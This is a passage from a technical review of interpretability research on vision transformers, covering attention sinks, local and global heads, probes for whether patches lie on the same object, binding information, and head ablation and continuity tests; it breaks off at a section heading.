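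*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers by setting their values to zero. For some sinks, this hardly changed the patches' final representations. These sinks served only to absorb attention weight, and the representations did change when the researchers gave such a sink an ordinary value or blocked attention to it. For other sinks, zeroing the value had a large effect because they were sending shared information to the rest of the image. The same test would show which kind of sink the white background patches are in a same-different network. Until someone runs it, the attention to these patches in late layers could mean that they store the network's same-different judgment or that the attention heads have nothing left to compute.

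Sinks may also exaggerate the shift from local to global heads. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* reports that the CLS token's role as a sink shrinks in deeper layers, while patch tokens take over. The head score excludes attention to the CLS token but includes attention to background patches, so heads that do nothing could look local in early layers and global in later ones just because the sink moved from CLS to patches. This cannot explain the within-pair peak at layer 6, since that attention goes to the other object, but it might account for some of the change in the heads around the peak.

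### Comparison with distance

Researchers had described a shift from local to global attention before anyone looked for it in same-different networks, though they defined "local" by distance. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the paper that introduced the vision transformer, averaged how far each patch is from the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. With $r_{ij}$ as the distance in pixels between patches $i$ and $j$, and $n$ patches in all, a head's attention distance on one image is

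$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, r_{ij} .$$

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far across the image each head attends, using 5,000 images and networks pretrained on a very large photograph collection. The two lowest layers had both short-range and long-range heads, while every head in the two highest layers was long-range. Large networks trained only on the much smaller ImageNet did not learn to attend locally in their early layers, and their accuracy was much lower. Lepori and colleagues draw on this result to suggest that the amount of pretraining data determines whether the two stages appear.

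The distance that attention covers doesn't always show whether it stays within one object. In a photograph, attention from a zebra's head to its hind leg covers a long distance within one object, while attention between two touching cups crosses between objects. Distance and object membership are more closely related in the images of Lepori and colleagues, because each object is only two patches wide and the centres of its patches are at most 23 pixels apart. Any long-range attention from an object's patch must therefore leave the object.

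That makes the results for DINO puzzling. *Teaching Matters* (2022) measured attention distance in networks with different kinds of pretraining and found only global heads in the last layers of DINO and CLIP. But Lepori and colleagues found local and global heads mixed throughout DINO after same-different fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed the late heads, or they may behave differently on a white canvas than on a photograph. The two studies agree on MAE, where *Teaching Matters* also found a wide range of attention distances in the later layers. It found the same in BEiT, which also learned by filling in missing parts of images.

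### Comparison with similarity

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question that Lepori and colleagues asked. They tested 16 networks from six families on 2,001 photographs in which one odd object stands among a group of similar ones, such as a lemon among limes. In each photograph they chose one patch on the odd object and one on the group, and measured what share of each patch's attention fell on the odd object, the group and the background. In most networks, attention to the same kind of object dominated in early layers, and attention to other objects or the background grew in later ones.

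However, Pan and colleagues counted the whole group as "the same", so attention from one lime to another falls into the same category as attention from one half of a lime to the other half. In the terms of Lepori and colleagues, this category combines within-object attention with within-pair attention for matching pairs, which a study of sameness needs to separate. The result supports a general move from grouping to context but provides little evidence about when a network compares two matching objects.

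Pan and colleagues also looked for the shift in the weights themselves, without using any images. A head's score for two tokens depends on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into a sum of simpler parts:

$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j = \sum_n \sigma_n\, (h_i^\top u_n)(v_n^\top h_j).$$

Each part, or mode, pairs a direction $u_n$ in the reading token with a direction $v_n$ in the token that it attends to, and $\sigma_n$ gives the mode's strength. If $u_n$ and $v_n$ point the same way, tokens with a lot of that feature attend to one another. If they are at right angles, a token with one feature attends to tokens with another. Pan and colleagues summarised each head by the average cosine between the paired directions, weighted by strength. A head with two modes of strength 3 and 1 and cosines 0.9 and 0.1 would get

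$$\frac{3 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.1}{3 + 1} = 0.7 ,$$

and would attend mainly to tokens resembling the one that is reading.

These averages were high in early layers and lower in later ones, and in some networks they fell to zero in the middle layers. In the DINO networks and in SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels much as MAE does, however, the average rose again in the last few layers. SimMIM lost this late rise after it was fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. But MAE still had no separate stages after fine-tuning on discrimination or RMTS, so training on a new task does not always reorganise attention in this way.

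A head that checks for sameness would presumably attend to similar tokens, so the general decline in similarity suggests that later heads mostly do something else, at least in networks trained on photographs. A head could also find the other object by a feature unrelated to matching, such as "not white", and a later MLP could then make the comparison. Such a head would attend across the pair equally strongly whether or not the objects matched. Lepori and colleagues' averages cannot show whether this happens, because they pool "same" and "different" images.

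*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the analysis of modes by testing whether they depend on what a patch contains or where it is. It splits each token's vector into three parts: the average over all images and positions, the average additional effect of the token's position, and the remainder, which is treated as content. In both a supervised network and DINOv2, content accounted for most of the interaction between queries and keys, and heads specialised in content, position or a combination of the two. DINOv2 relied more than the supervised network on modes that link content to position.

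This distinction would help explain the example heads. The left-to-right head in layer 1 presumably uses position, while the cross-object head in layer 6 can't rely on a fixed offset, since the objects appear in random places. Nobody has yet applied the decomposition to a network fine-tuned on same-different judgements. Doing so would explain why a head attends where it does, but not what information it takes from there.

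### Accuracy without the two stages, and the reverse

DINO and MAE do well on discrimination without the two stages. MAE outscores the supervised ImageNet network on both tasks, although that network has the two stages.

However, DINO and MAE may rely mostly on the shortcut of comparing only colours. Any patch containing a fair amount of a red star is enough to tell that the star is red, but each patch holds only about a quarter of an object's outline. A network may therefore need an early within-object stage to compare shapes that span several patches, and DINO and MAE may do without one because they seldom compare shapes. Testing them on pairs with the same colour but different shapes would help to settle this.

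A model can have both stages and still fail at the task. Lepori and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on their photorealistic images. In CLIP, which classifies most of these images correctly, within-object, within-pair and background attention peaked at layers 3, 6 and 10, the same layers as before. Background attention was higher in the early layers, probably because these scenes have detailed backgrounds. DINOv2 also showed two stages, even though its accuracy was at chance.

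Lepori and colleagues note that DINOv2's pattern was looser than CLIP's on these images and suggest that this might explain its failure, but an ill-suited threshold for "same" might explain it equally well. Either way, DINOv2 failed even though it attended to the right object at roughly the right depth.

Neither exception shows that CLIP's own pattern has no effect on its answers. The cross-object heads in layer 6 may be essential to CLIP even if MAE works without such a stage. To find out, researchers would have to remove those heads and see whether CLIP still answers correctly.

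## What probes reveal about which patches belong together

In a network with 16-pixel patches, each object in Lepori and colleagues' images covers four patches, so the network has to combine information from four tokens before it can compare whole shapes. Attention maps show that an object's patches attend to one another in early layers, but not whether the tokens end up encoding that they belong together. Li and colleagues used probes to look for this information.

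Researchers recorded the tokens of several frozen pretrained vision transformers after each layer, using photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have outlined every object. A probe took two tokens $x$ and $y$ from the same photograph and output the probability that their patches lay on the same object, a relation called *IsSameObject*. The main network, DINOv2-Large, cuts each photograph into 1,369 patches, which makes nearly a million pairs, so each round of training used a random sample of 64 patches per image.

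### Four kinds of probe

Li and colleagues compared probes that combine the two tokens in different ways. In the formulas, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $b$ is a learned constant.

| Probe | Formula | How it combines the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(Wx + Wy + b)$ | Adds a weighted sum of each token |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k + b)$ | Multiplies each coordinate of one token by the same coordinate of the other |
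| Quadratic | $\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$ | Multiplies learned mixtures of coordinates |
| Pointwise | $p^\top q$, with $p = \text{softmax}(W_c x + b)$ and $q = \text{softmax}(W_c y + b)$ | Labels each token separately, then compares the labels |

In the quadratic probe, $W_2$ is a copy of $W_1$ with the signs of some rows reversed. If $w_r$ is row $r$ of $W_1$ and $s_r$ is its sign, $+1$ or $-1$, the score before squeezing is

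$$\sum_r s_r\,(w_r^\top x)(w_r^\top y) + b .$$

Agreement between two tokens along direction $w_r$ raises their score when $s_r$ is $+1$ and lowers it when $s_r$ is $-1$. The score is the same whichever token comes first, as it should be for a relation like "on the same object".

The pointwise probe came in two versions, one trained to predict the object's class and one to assign each patch to a numbered object. If the class version gives each of two patches a 90 per cent chance of being "car", the car class alone contributes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ to the score, even if the patches come from different cars.

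### Why a match needs a product

Suppose each token carries a single number, $+1$ or $-1$, and two tokens match when their numbers are equal.

| $x$ | $y$ | Match? | $x + y$ | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | Yes | $2$ | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | Yes | $-2$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | No | $0$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | No | $0$ | $-1$ |

The product is positive for every match and negative for every mismatch. No weighted sum can do this. Suppose $ux + vy + b$ were positive for both matches and negative for both mismatches. Adding its values for the two matches cancels the $u$ and $v$ terms and leaves $2b > 0$, but doing the same for the two mismatches leaves $2b < 0$, which is a contradiction.

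The linear probe would therefore fail even if every token carried a clear label for its object. It can still beat chance slightly by learning, for instance, that a patch from a large object is more likely to share its object with another patch. Li and colleagues found that the quadratic probes did much better than the linear one and took this to mean that the network represents *IsSameObject* in quadratic form. But quadratic probes would have the same advantage on any task that requires matching two separate vectors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the network stores the information.

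The full quadratic probe outperformed the diagonal one, so the relevant information is spread over combinations of coordinates. It also outperformed both pointwise probes. The pointwise probe that predicts class cannot tell two cars apart, so the quadratic probe's advantage over it means the tokens must contain more than class. The comparison with the probe that predicts object numbers is less fair, because "object 3" has no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next.

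An attention head computes a score of the same form, $h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$, so a head could use the relation directly to send attention within an object if its query and key matrices picked out the right directions. Li and colleagues also tried the next layer's query and key matrices in place of the probe's learned ones, and these predicted *IsSameObject* less well. But that test summed the scores of all the heads in the layer, so it could easily have missed a single head that tracked objects. *Objects as Addresses* tested the heads one at a time and found some that separate individual objects well.

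### Results on photographs

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K lie on different objects, so always guessing "different" gives a baseline accuracy of 72.6 per cent. The table gives the quadratic probe's best accuracy in each network, the depth at which it occurred (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end), and the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removes.

| Network | Depth | Best accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
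|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 51 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5 | 54 |
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 59 |
| Supervised ImageNet (large) | 0.39 | 84.2 | 42 |
| CLIP (large) | 0.65 | 82.9 | 38 |
| MAE (large) | 0.13 | 76.3 | 14 |

A baseline with only one learned threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings reached 77.16 per cent, more than the best MAE probe. Later studies disagree about whether MAE binds objects this poorly.

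The four large networks have similar architectures, so Li and colleagues conclude that binding depends on what a network learned to do in pretraining. For example, DINO's training on altered views of one image may favour features that stay constant across an object. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) supports this conclusion. It tested how well similarities between a network's patches predicted people's judgements of whether two dots in a scene lay on the same object. Transformers trained with the DINO objective came closest to the human judgements, and the training objective mattered more than the architecture, although the set of models did not fully separate the two.

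An accuracy of 90.2 per cent does not measure how well a network separates individual objects, because some pairs, such as a patch on a dog and a patch on a horse, are easy to tell apart by class. For this reason, *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) trains a quadratic probe on all pairs of object patches but tests it only on pairs from the same category.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe correctly rejected pairs of patches from different objects less often when the objects belonged to the same class. The gap was 12 to 13 points at the layer where it was largest, and it remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance, which also predicts whether two patches share an object. A threshold on the similarity of the two tokens showed a gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so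 class affects the learned probe more than it affects plain similarity.

### Splitting a token into features and binding

To study the binding information by itself, Li and colleagues assume that each token is a sum of two parts:

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t) + b(x_t).$$

The part $f$ holds what the patch looks like in its context, such as its texture and shape, and $b$ holds the information about which other patches share its object. Suppose an image contains two identical cars, A and B, and compare the same patch on each, such as the left headlight. The features should be almost equal and nearly cancel:

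$$h(x_{B}) - h(x_{A}) \approx b(x_{B}) - b(x_{A}).$$

If the network gives each car its own binding vector, the difference between matching tokens of two identical cars should be roughly the same for the headlight, the door and the wheel. Li and colleagues placed four copies of one red car in an image, each aligned with the patch grid in exactly the same way. They subtracted car A's tokens from those of the other three and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Along the first three directions, the differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of cars B, C and D.

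A few directions are therefore enough to tell the copies apart, but position alone could produce the same clusters. Every patch of car B lies at the same offset from its counterpart on car A, so if tokens encoded only their coordinates, the differences for car B would still be alike and would differ from those for cars C and D. Li and colleagues deliberately assign any difference in position to the binding part, since nothing else distinguishes identical objects. But a model could encode where every patch lies without encoding which patches make up one car.

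Identical patches are rare in ordinary photographs, so for later experiments Li and colleagues used the trained probe to isolate the binding part, computing it as $b(x) = h(x)^\top W$, where $W$ is the probe's matrix. They acknowledge that they are assuming features and binding separate cleanly. Singal's result gives a reason to doubt this, because if $W$ also responds to class, $b$ will contain class information.

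### Identical cars through the layers

In another test, Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. They applied the trained probe at each layer of DINOv2-Large and mapped which patches it joined. In early layers, the probe joined patches with similar surfaces, such as those on the cars and the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, it mostly joined patches of the same object. In later layers, it increasingly joined patches across all the red cars.

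A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, made the scores easier to follow. Up to about layer 12 of 24, scores between patches on different objects stayed near 0, as they should. Scores between patches on the same object began around 0.5 and moved towards 1 with depth, although some remained near 0 even in deep layers. Scores between patches on the two identical cars also rose, and by the last layer many were close to 1.

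This pattern is compatible with accuracy peaking about three quarters of the way through the network. Most ADE20K pairs involve different classes, so a later layer can be more accurate overall while being worse at separating identical objects.

Li and colleagues suggest that the network first uses position to keep similar objects apart, then discards it to make room for semantic information. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21, which supports this idea. But the identical cars had started to merge well before that layer, so the loss of position can explain only the end of the merging.

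Singal's results, which come from more images, complicate Li and colleagues' account of the layers. In DINOv2-Large, the extra confusion between objects of the same class was greatest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 points by the end. If late layers generally grouped patches by class, this gap should have grown. Singal treats the results as suggestive because they cover only four layers per network, but Li and colleagues' account is based on only a few composed images.

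Late layers can also distinguish identical objects. *Objects as Addresses* reports that heads in layer 10 of 12 of the base-size DINOv2 and DINOv3 attend to separate regions for pixel-identical copies of a zebra. Heads compute their queries and keys from the tokens, so the tokens at that layer must still contain the information separating the copies. Li and colleagues' probe may have missed this information because it was trained on ordinary photographs, which seldom required it to separate exact copies.

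### Attention and the shuffling test

If the network uses *IsSameObject* to direct attention, patches with high probe scores at one layer should attend to each other at the next. Li and colleagues tested this on the image with two cars and a boat. In two middle layers, the correlations between probe score and attention weight were 0.163 and 0.201. Both are statistically significant, but the probe score accounts for only about 3 and 4 per cent of the variation in attention. A strong correlation was unlikely because attention has many other uses. Even a strong correlation would not show that the binding signal guides attention, because patches of one object also tend to look alike, and that similarity could raise both the probe score and the attention weight.

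In the shuffling test, Li and colleagues took the binding part of each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and swapped it at random with those of other patches in the image. They then trained new linear classifiers on the altered tokens for semantic segmentation and instance segmentation. Semantic segmentation labels each patch with a class, while instance segmentation also separates individual objects. The scores, out of 100, measure how much the predicted regions overlap with the true ones.

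| Share of binding vectors shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

Instance segmentation performance falls by about a fifth, as expected if the shuffled part helps to separate objects. But semantic segmentation, which does not require telling one car from another, also falls by about a ninth, so the shuffled vectors probably contain class information as well. Li and colleagues do not report what happens when they shuffle an equally large but unrelated part of each token, so some of the damage may come from merely disturbing the tokens. The same applies to the training loss, which measures how far the network falls short of its original goal, because many kinds of damage would probably raise it.

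They also added binding information by replacing each patch's binding vector with the average over its object, using the human outlines to define the objects. The instance segmentation score rose from 35.14 to 37.02. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the averaging gives the classifier information from the correct outlines.

Li and colleagues state that they do not establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on these tasks. The new classifiers are also not part of the original network, so the experiment shows that the shuffled information is useful to a classifier trained to read it, but does not show how the network itself uses it.

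### Binding information in bits

Besides grouping patches, a network that compares objects must represent which colour belongs to which shape. Otherwise it could not distinguish an image of a red square and a blue circle from one of a blue square and a red circle, since both contain the same colours and shapes. Huang and colleagues developed a way to measure how much information about these pairings a representation contains.

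They describe a scene with two lists of yes-or-no entries. The feature code $F$ lists which features are present, such as red or square. The object code $O$ lists which combinations are present, such as a red square. For a representation $Z$, binding information is the reduction in uncertainty about the object code:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at $Z$, in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. Some of the reduction comes merely from learning which features are present, so a stricter measure subtracts it:

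$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

In the example with two equally likely scenes, the feature code is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. A representation that identified the scene would contain one bit by either measure.

Nobody can compute $H(O \mid Z)$ directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it from the error of a probe. A probe's average cross-entropy error can't be lower than the true uncertainty, so this method gives a lower bound on the binding information, which a better probe can raise.

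The main test used DINOv2-Large and synthetic images with 18 objects each, drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. The test images used sets of colours and shapes that never occurred together in training. The uncertainty about the object code was 39.9 bits. Some uncertainty remains once the features are known, and the last column shows how much of it each probe resolved.

| Tokens and probe | Bits recovered | Share of all binding information | Share beyond features |
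|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, linear | 5.7 | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| CLS, quadratic | 17.9 | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| CLS, deep network | 19.4 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens, attention probe | 36.8 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe on the CLS token recovers almost nothing beyond the features themselves. The quadratic probe recovers nearly as much as a deep network with many more parameters, so products capture most of the available information. Huang and colleagues then made the probe use one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, regardless of how they were combined. This probe lost only 2.4 bits, which suggests that the CLS token stores combinations in much the same way across colours and shapes.

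The patch tokens contain far more binding information than the CLS token, but there are many more of them. The attention probe on the patch tokens nearly always gave the most weight to the patch with the object in question. If that patch shows both the object's colour and its shape, the probe can read the combination there even if the network hasn't linked separate patches.

The amount of binding information also cannot show that a network has worked anything out, because Huang and colleagues prove that this information never increases from one layer to the next. The original pixels contain at least as much of it as any token. A high score therefore means that the information survived and that a fairly simple probe could extract it.

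For other tests they combined the CLS token with the average of the patch tokens. The share recovered beyond features fell as they added colours and shapes. In rendered scenes it fell from 58.7 to 45.0 per cent as a lower camera made objects hide more of one another. On natural photographs labelled with colours, DINOv2-Large reached 41.8 per cent and CLIP 45.8 per cent, close to their 41.8 and 47.7 per cent on synthetic shapes. Giving CLIP larger images improved its score on every dataset. Although occlusion lowered the share recovered in these tests, Singal found that it made almost no difference to *IsSameObject* after matching objects for size, so the two kinds of binding may have different weaknesses.

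### What a successful probe establishes

Researchers who study language models have long debated what a successful probe shows beyond the presence of information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe itself has learned rather than what the network represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same probe on arbitrary labels that it could learn only by memorising them. A trustworthy probe should do well on the real task and badly on this control. For identifying parts of speech, linear and bilinear probes (the family that includes the quadratic probe) did better on this test than small neural networks of similar accuracy. The results of Li and colleagues provide a partial check, because the same kind of probe scored 90.2 per cent on DINOv2-Large and 76.3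 per cent on MAE, a difference that the probe's capacity alone cannot explain.

A probe may also rely on a related property instead of the intended one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that succeeds by recognising individual words. A probe for *IsSameObject* could similarly rely on class, position or surface similarity.

Even if the probe reads the right property, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later steps, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In controlled tests, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property with high accuracy even when the model's task did not require it. Huang and colleagues accept that this limit applies to their measurements of binding.

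Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that the information a probe can read from a token may differ from what the model uses. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes and trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens. They then copied tokens between runs on different images to see which ones changed the answer. In the final layers, probes could read the count from an object's token with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing the token had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate on these tokens, but copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. Probes could read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the last layers.

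The weak results in the middle layers don't prove that those tokens lacked the count, because a linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, as it did with *IsSameObject*. Still, a researcher who looked for the tokens from which a probe could best read the count would have chosen final-layer object tokens that no longer affected the answer.

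## What changes when single heads are removed or edited

A probe can find information in a token without showing which part of the network put it there. To trace the source, researchers switch off or edit individual attention heads and record what changes. Two studies from 2026 did this for object binding, using frozen networks that had never been trained to judge sameness. Their results therefore identify candidate heads for an early step of the task, but the heads that compare two objects are still unknown.

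### Ablation and patching

Heads are easy to remove because a layer simply adds up their contributions. If $o_i^h$ is the output of head $h$ at token $i$, and $W_O^h$ is the matrix that maps it back to 768 numbers, the attention step adds

$$\sum_h W_O^h\, o_i^h$$

to the residual stream. Zero ablation sets one head's $o_i^h$ to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of $N$ images:

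$$o_i^h(x) \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} o_i^h(x_n).$$

Replacing a head's output with its average across images (mean ablation) is usually a fairer test than setting it to zero. A head may add much the same vector to every image, and later layers may depend on that constant. Zeroing the head removes the constant, which can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies from image to image. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* warns that even mean ablation can push the network into states it never normally reaches. For instance, the average of a head's outputs for red and blue objects may not represent any colour.

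Activation patching replaces a head's output on one image with its output on another. For example, a researcher might run the network on a picture of a red star and a blue star, but copy in one head's output from a picture of two red stars. If the answer moves towards "same", information about the difference between the two pictures passes through that head. Ablation tests more broadly whether the network needs any image-specific information from the head.

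If removing a head has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the head does nothing in normal use, because other heads may compensate. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of every head in several language models by a learned number between 0 and 1, and repeated the fit from ten random starts. Across their tasks, 84 per cent of heads helped or hurt performance in at least one fit. But in most of the models, fewer than 5 per cent of heads helped in every fit on syntax and common-sense questions. Evidently, several subsets of heads could do the same job, so the effect of removing one head depends on which others are present.

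### Why the control heads come from the same layers

Removing any five heads will probably do some damage, so researchers test whether five particular heads matter by comparing them with randomly chosen ones. The random heads should come from the same layers, because damage in an early layer affects everything computed afterwards, while damage in the last layer affects very little. If the five chosen heads were all early and the random ones were spread over the whole network, removing the chosen heads could do more damage merely because of their depth.

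*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested a language model with 16 heads in its first layer. Zeroing four candidate heads in that layer cut accuracy on a test task from 84.3 to 15.1 per cent, while zeroing four others left it at 84.7 per cent. The two ablations harmed the model's general text prediction about equally, so the candidates' effect was specific to the task. Removing the candidates one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, a total of 36.6, compared with 69.2 points when all four were removed together, so testing only single heads would have underestimated their effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also drew its random comparison heads from specific layers.

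Testing the network on a control task is also useful, because a head whose removal ruins same-different judgements might be one that the network relies on for almost every task. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked the heads of four video transformers by their importance for recognising actions. In one of them, V-JEPA, removing about half the heads, starting with the least important, barely changed performance on any of four tasks. Removing the most important heads first quickly lowered performance on all four.

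### Twin blobs and broken outlines

Gestalt psychologists proposed that people group visual elements that lie on one smooth curve, a principle called continuity. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether vision transformers use continuity to decide which patches belong together, and whether particular heads are responsible.

Tartaglini and Lepori's main images contain two copies of the same random blob, 5 to 12 pixels apart. The copies have the same shape, colour and texture, so a probe can't separate them by appearance. The researchers trained the quadratic probe of Li and colleagues to classify whether two patches came from the same copy, with a separate probe for every layer of seven frozen networks. Always giving the more common answer would score 50.1 per cent.

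They then tested the probes on two kinds of scrambled image. In one, they rotated every patch of an object by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the other, they shuffled an object's patches among the positions it already occupied. Both changes preserve the patches' content and the object's overall position but break its outline. A second set of images used open curves instead of blobs. The table gives each network's percentage accuracy at its best layer. For scrambled images, it gives the higher of the two scores.

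| Network | Whole blobs | Scrambled blobs | Whole curves | Scrambled curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 76.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.7 | 87.2 | 97.3 | 80.7 |
| MAE | 99.0 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 79.2 |
| Supervised ImageNet, 16-pixel patches | 95.5 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 77.7 |
| Supervised ImageNet, 32-pixel patches | 95.5 | 83.6 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3 | 81.3 | 89.9 | 80.5 |
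| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 90.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

Breaking the outline lowers accuracy in every network, by 6 to 12 points for blobs and 9 to 17 for curves. Tartaglini and Lepori conclude that continuity contributes to binding alongside other cues. They must be strong cues, since the probes still get more than 80 per cent of the scrambled blob pairs right. Distance is the obvious candidate, because two patches of one blob usually lie closer together than two patches of different blobs.

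The drop in accuracy may overstate the role of continuity. The probes were trained only on whole objects, so some of the drop could come from testing them on a kind of image that wasn't in their training data. Training a second set of probes on scrambled images would show how much.

### Heads that respond to a continuous outline

To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori used images of a single blob. They picked a patch on its outline and slid the patch's content away from its proper alignment by $t$ pixels in either direction, so that at $t=0$ the outline ran smoothly through it. For each head, they recorded the largest attention weight from the neighbouring outline patches to this patch, $a_{\text{smooth}}(t)$. They then rotated the patch's content by 90 or 270 degrees, which breaks the curve without changing the pixels, and measured again to get $a_{\text{rotated}}(t)$. The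 continuity sensitivity index is the ratio of the two, with a floor of 1:

$$S(t) = \max\!\left(1,\ \frac{a_{\text{smooth}}(t)}{a_{\text{rotated}}(t)}\right).$$

If the neighbours give the patch 0.24 of their attention when the curve is smooth and 0.03 when it is broken, the index is 8. Weights of 0.008 and 0.001 would also give 8, so a head can score high while attending very little to the curve. Because the index cannot go below 1, a head that attended twice as much to broken outlines would score 1, the same as a head that attends equally to both.

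Every pretrained network had some heads with a high index at $t=0$, mostly in the first four layers. In the heads with the highest index, such as head 10 in layer 1 of CLIP (counting both from 0), attention peaked when the outline was aligned and fell steadily as the patch moved out of line. In two untrained networks, every head had an index of 1 except in the first layer, where heads work almost directly on pixels. Sensitivity to continuity is therefore mostly learned.

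Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the measurement at $t=0$ on the open curves and on photographed objects from ImageNet. They compared the scores of all 144 heads between each pair of image sets and found an average correlation of 0.664. Heads that score highly on drawings therefore tend to score highly on photographs too, but scores on one set account for only about 44 per cent of the variation in scores on another.

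These heads are at the depth where attention stays mostly within objects in Lepori and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP network. They could help assemble objects there, but nobody has checked whether they keep this role after fine-tuning.

### Removing the five highest-scoring heads

For the probe at each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori took the five heads with the highest index in the layers leading up to it and mean-ablated them together. If these heads specifically support binding by continuity, removing them should hurt the probe more on whole objects than on scrambled ones. With $\Delta$ as the loss in accuracy, they defined

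$$\text{selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{whole}} - \Delta_{\text{scrambled}} .$$

If accuracy fell by 6 points on whole blobs and by 2 on scrambled ones, selectivity would be 4 points. This measure discounts general damage to the tokens, which should affect both kinds of image.

They also ablated 20 random sets of heads at every layer. Each random set contained the same number of heads from each layer as the five chosen heads. The chosen heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer of each network. Tartaglini and Lepori call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary".

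According to the paper, the test may be too strict because many networks have far more than five heads that respond to continuity. Some of the random sets probably include a few of these heads, which would shrink the difference.

However, looking for one successful layer per network makes the test more lenient. A set of heads with no special role would land in the top quarter of random sets at about one layer in four. If twelve layers gave independent results, it would do so at least once with probability

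$$1 - 0.75^{12} \approx 0.97 .$$

The layers share many of the ablated heads, so they are not independent and the true figure is lower. Even so, beating most random sets at a single layer is weak evidence. Using a fixed layer, or averaging over all of them, would give a stronger test.

This experiment also measures the accuracy of a probe. The ablation suggests that these heads help produce the information the probe uses, but the experiment doesn't test the network's own performance on a task.

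### How much proximity explains

Most pairs of nearby patches in a photograph lie on the same object, so a test of binding can easily become a test of distance. *Objects as Addresses* measures how serious this problem is, using a score called AUC, for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-object pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-object pair:

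$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{same}} > s_{\text{different}}).$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If two same-object pairs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two different-object pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, the same-object pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't require a threshold for calling a pair "same".

On COCO, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects, ranking pairs of patches by distance alone reaches an AUC of 0.79 for pairs on objects of one category. This ranking would look fairly good at binding even though it uses no information about objects.

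Sabri and colleagues removed this cue by matching the pairs in their test. Both members of every pair lie on the same category of object in the same image. For each offset, such as three rows and one column, they included as many pairs from one animal or person as from two different ones. Category, distance and direction therefore can't separate the two groups, and the AUC of proximity drops to chance.

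Matching the offsets between patches changes which heads look important. With pairs like those of Li and colleagues, knowing only whether two patches share a category gives an AUC of 0.948, and in an example with two buses, the best-scoring component of DINOv2 responds to both. Another component, the keys of one head in layer 9, scores 0.82 before the offsets are matched and 0.63 afterwards, so most of its apparent binding ability came from the distance between patches.

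### Attention separates individuals better than token similarity

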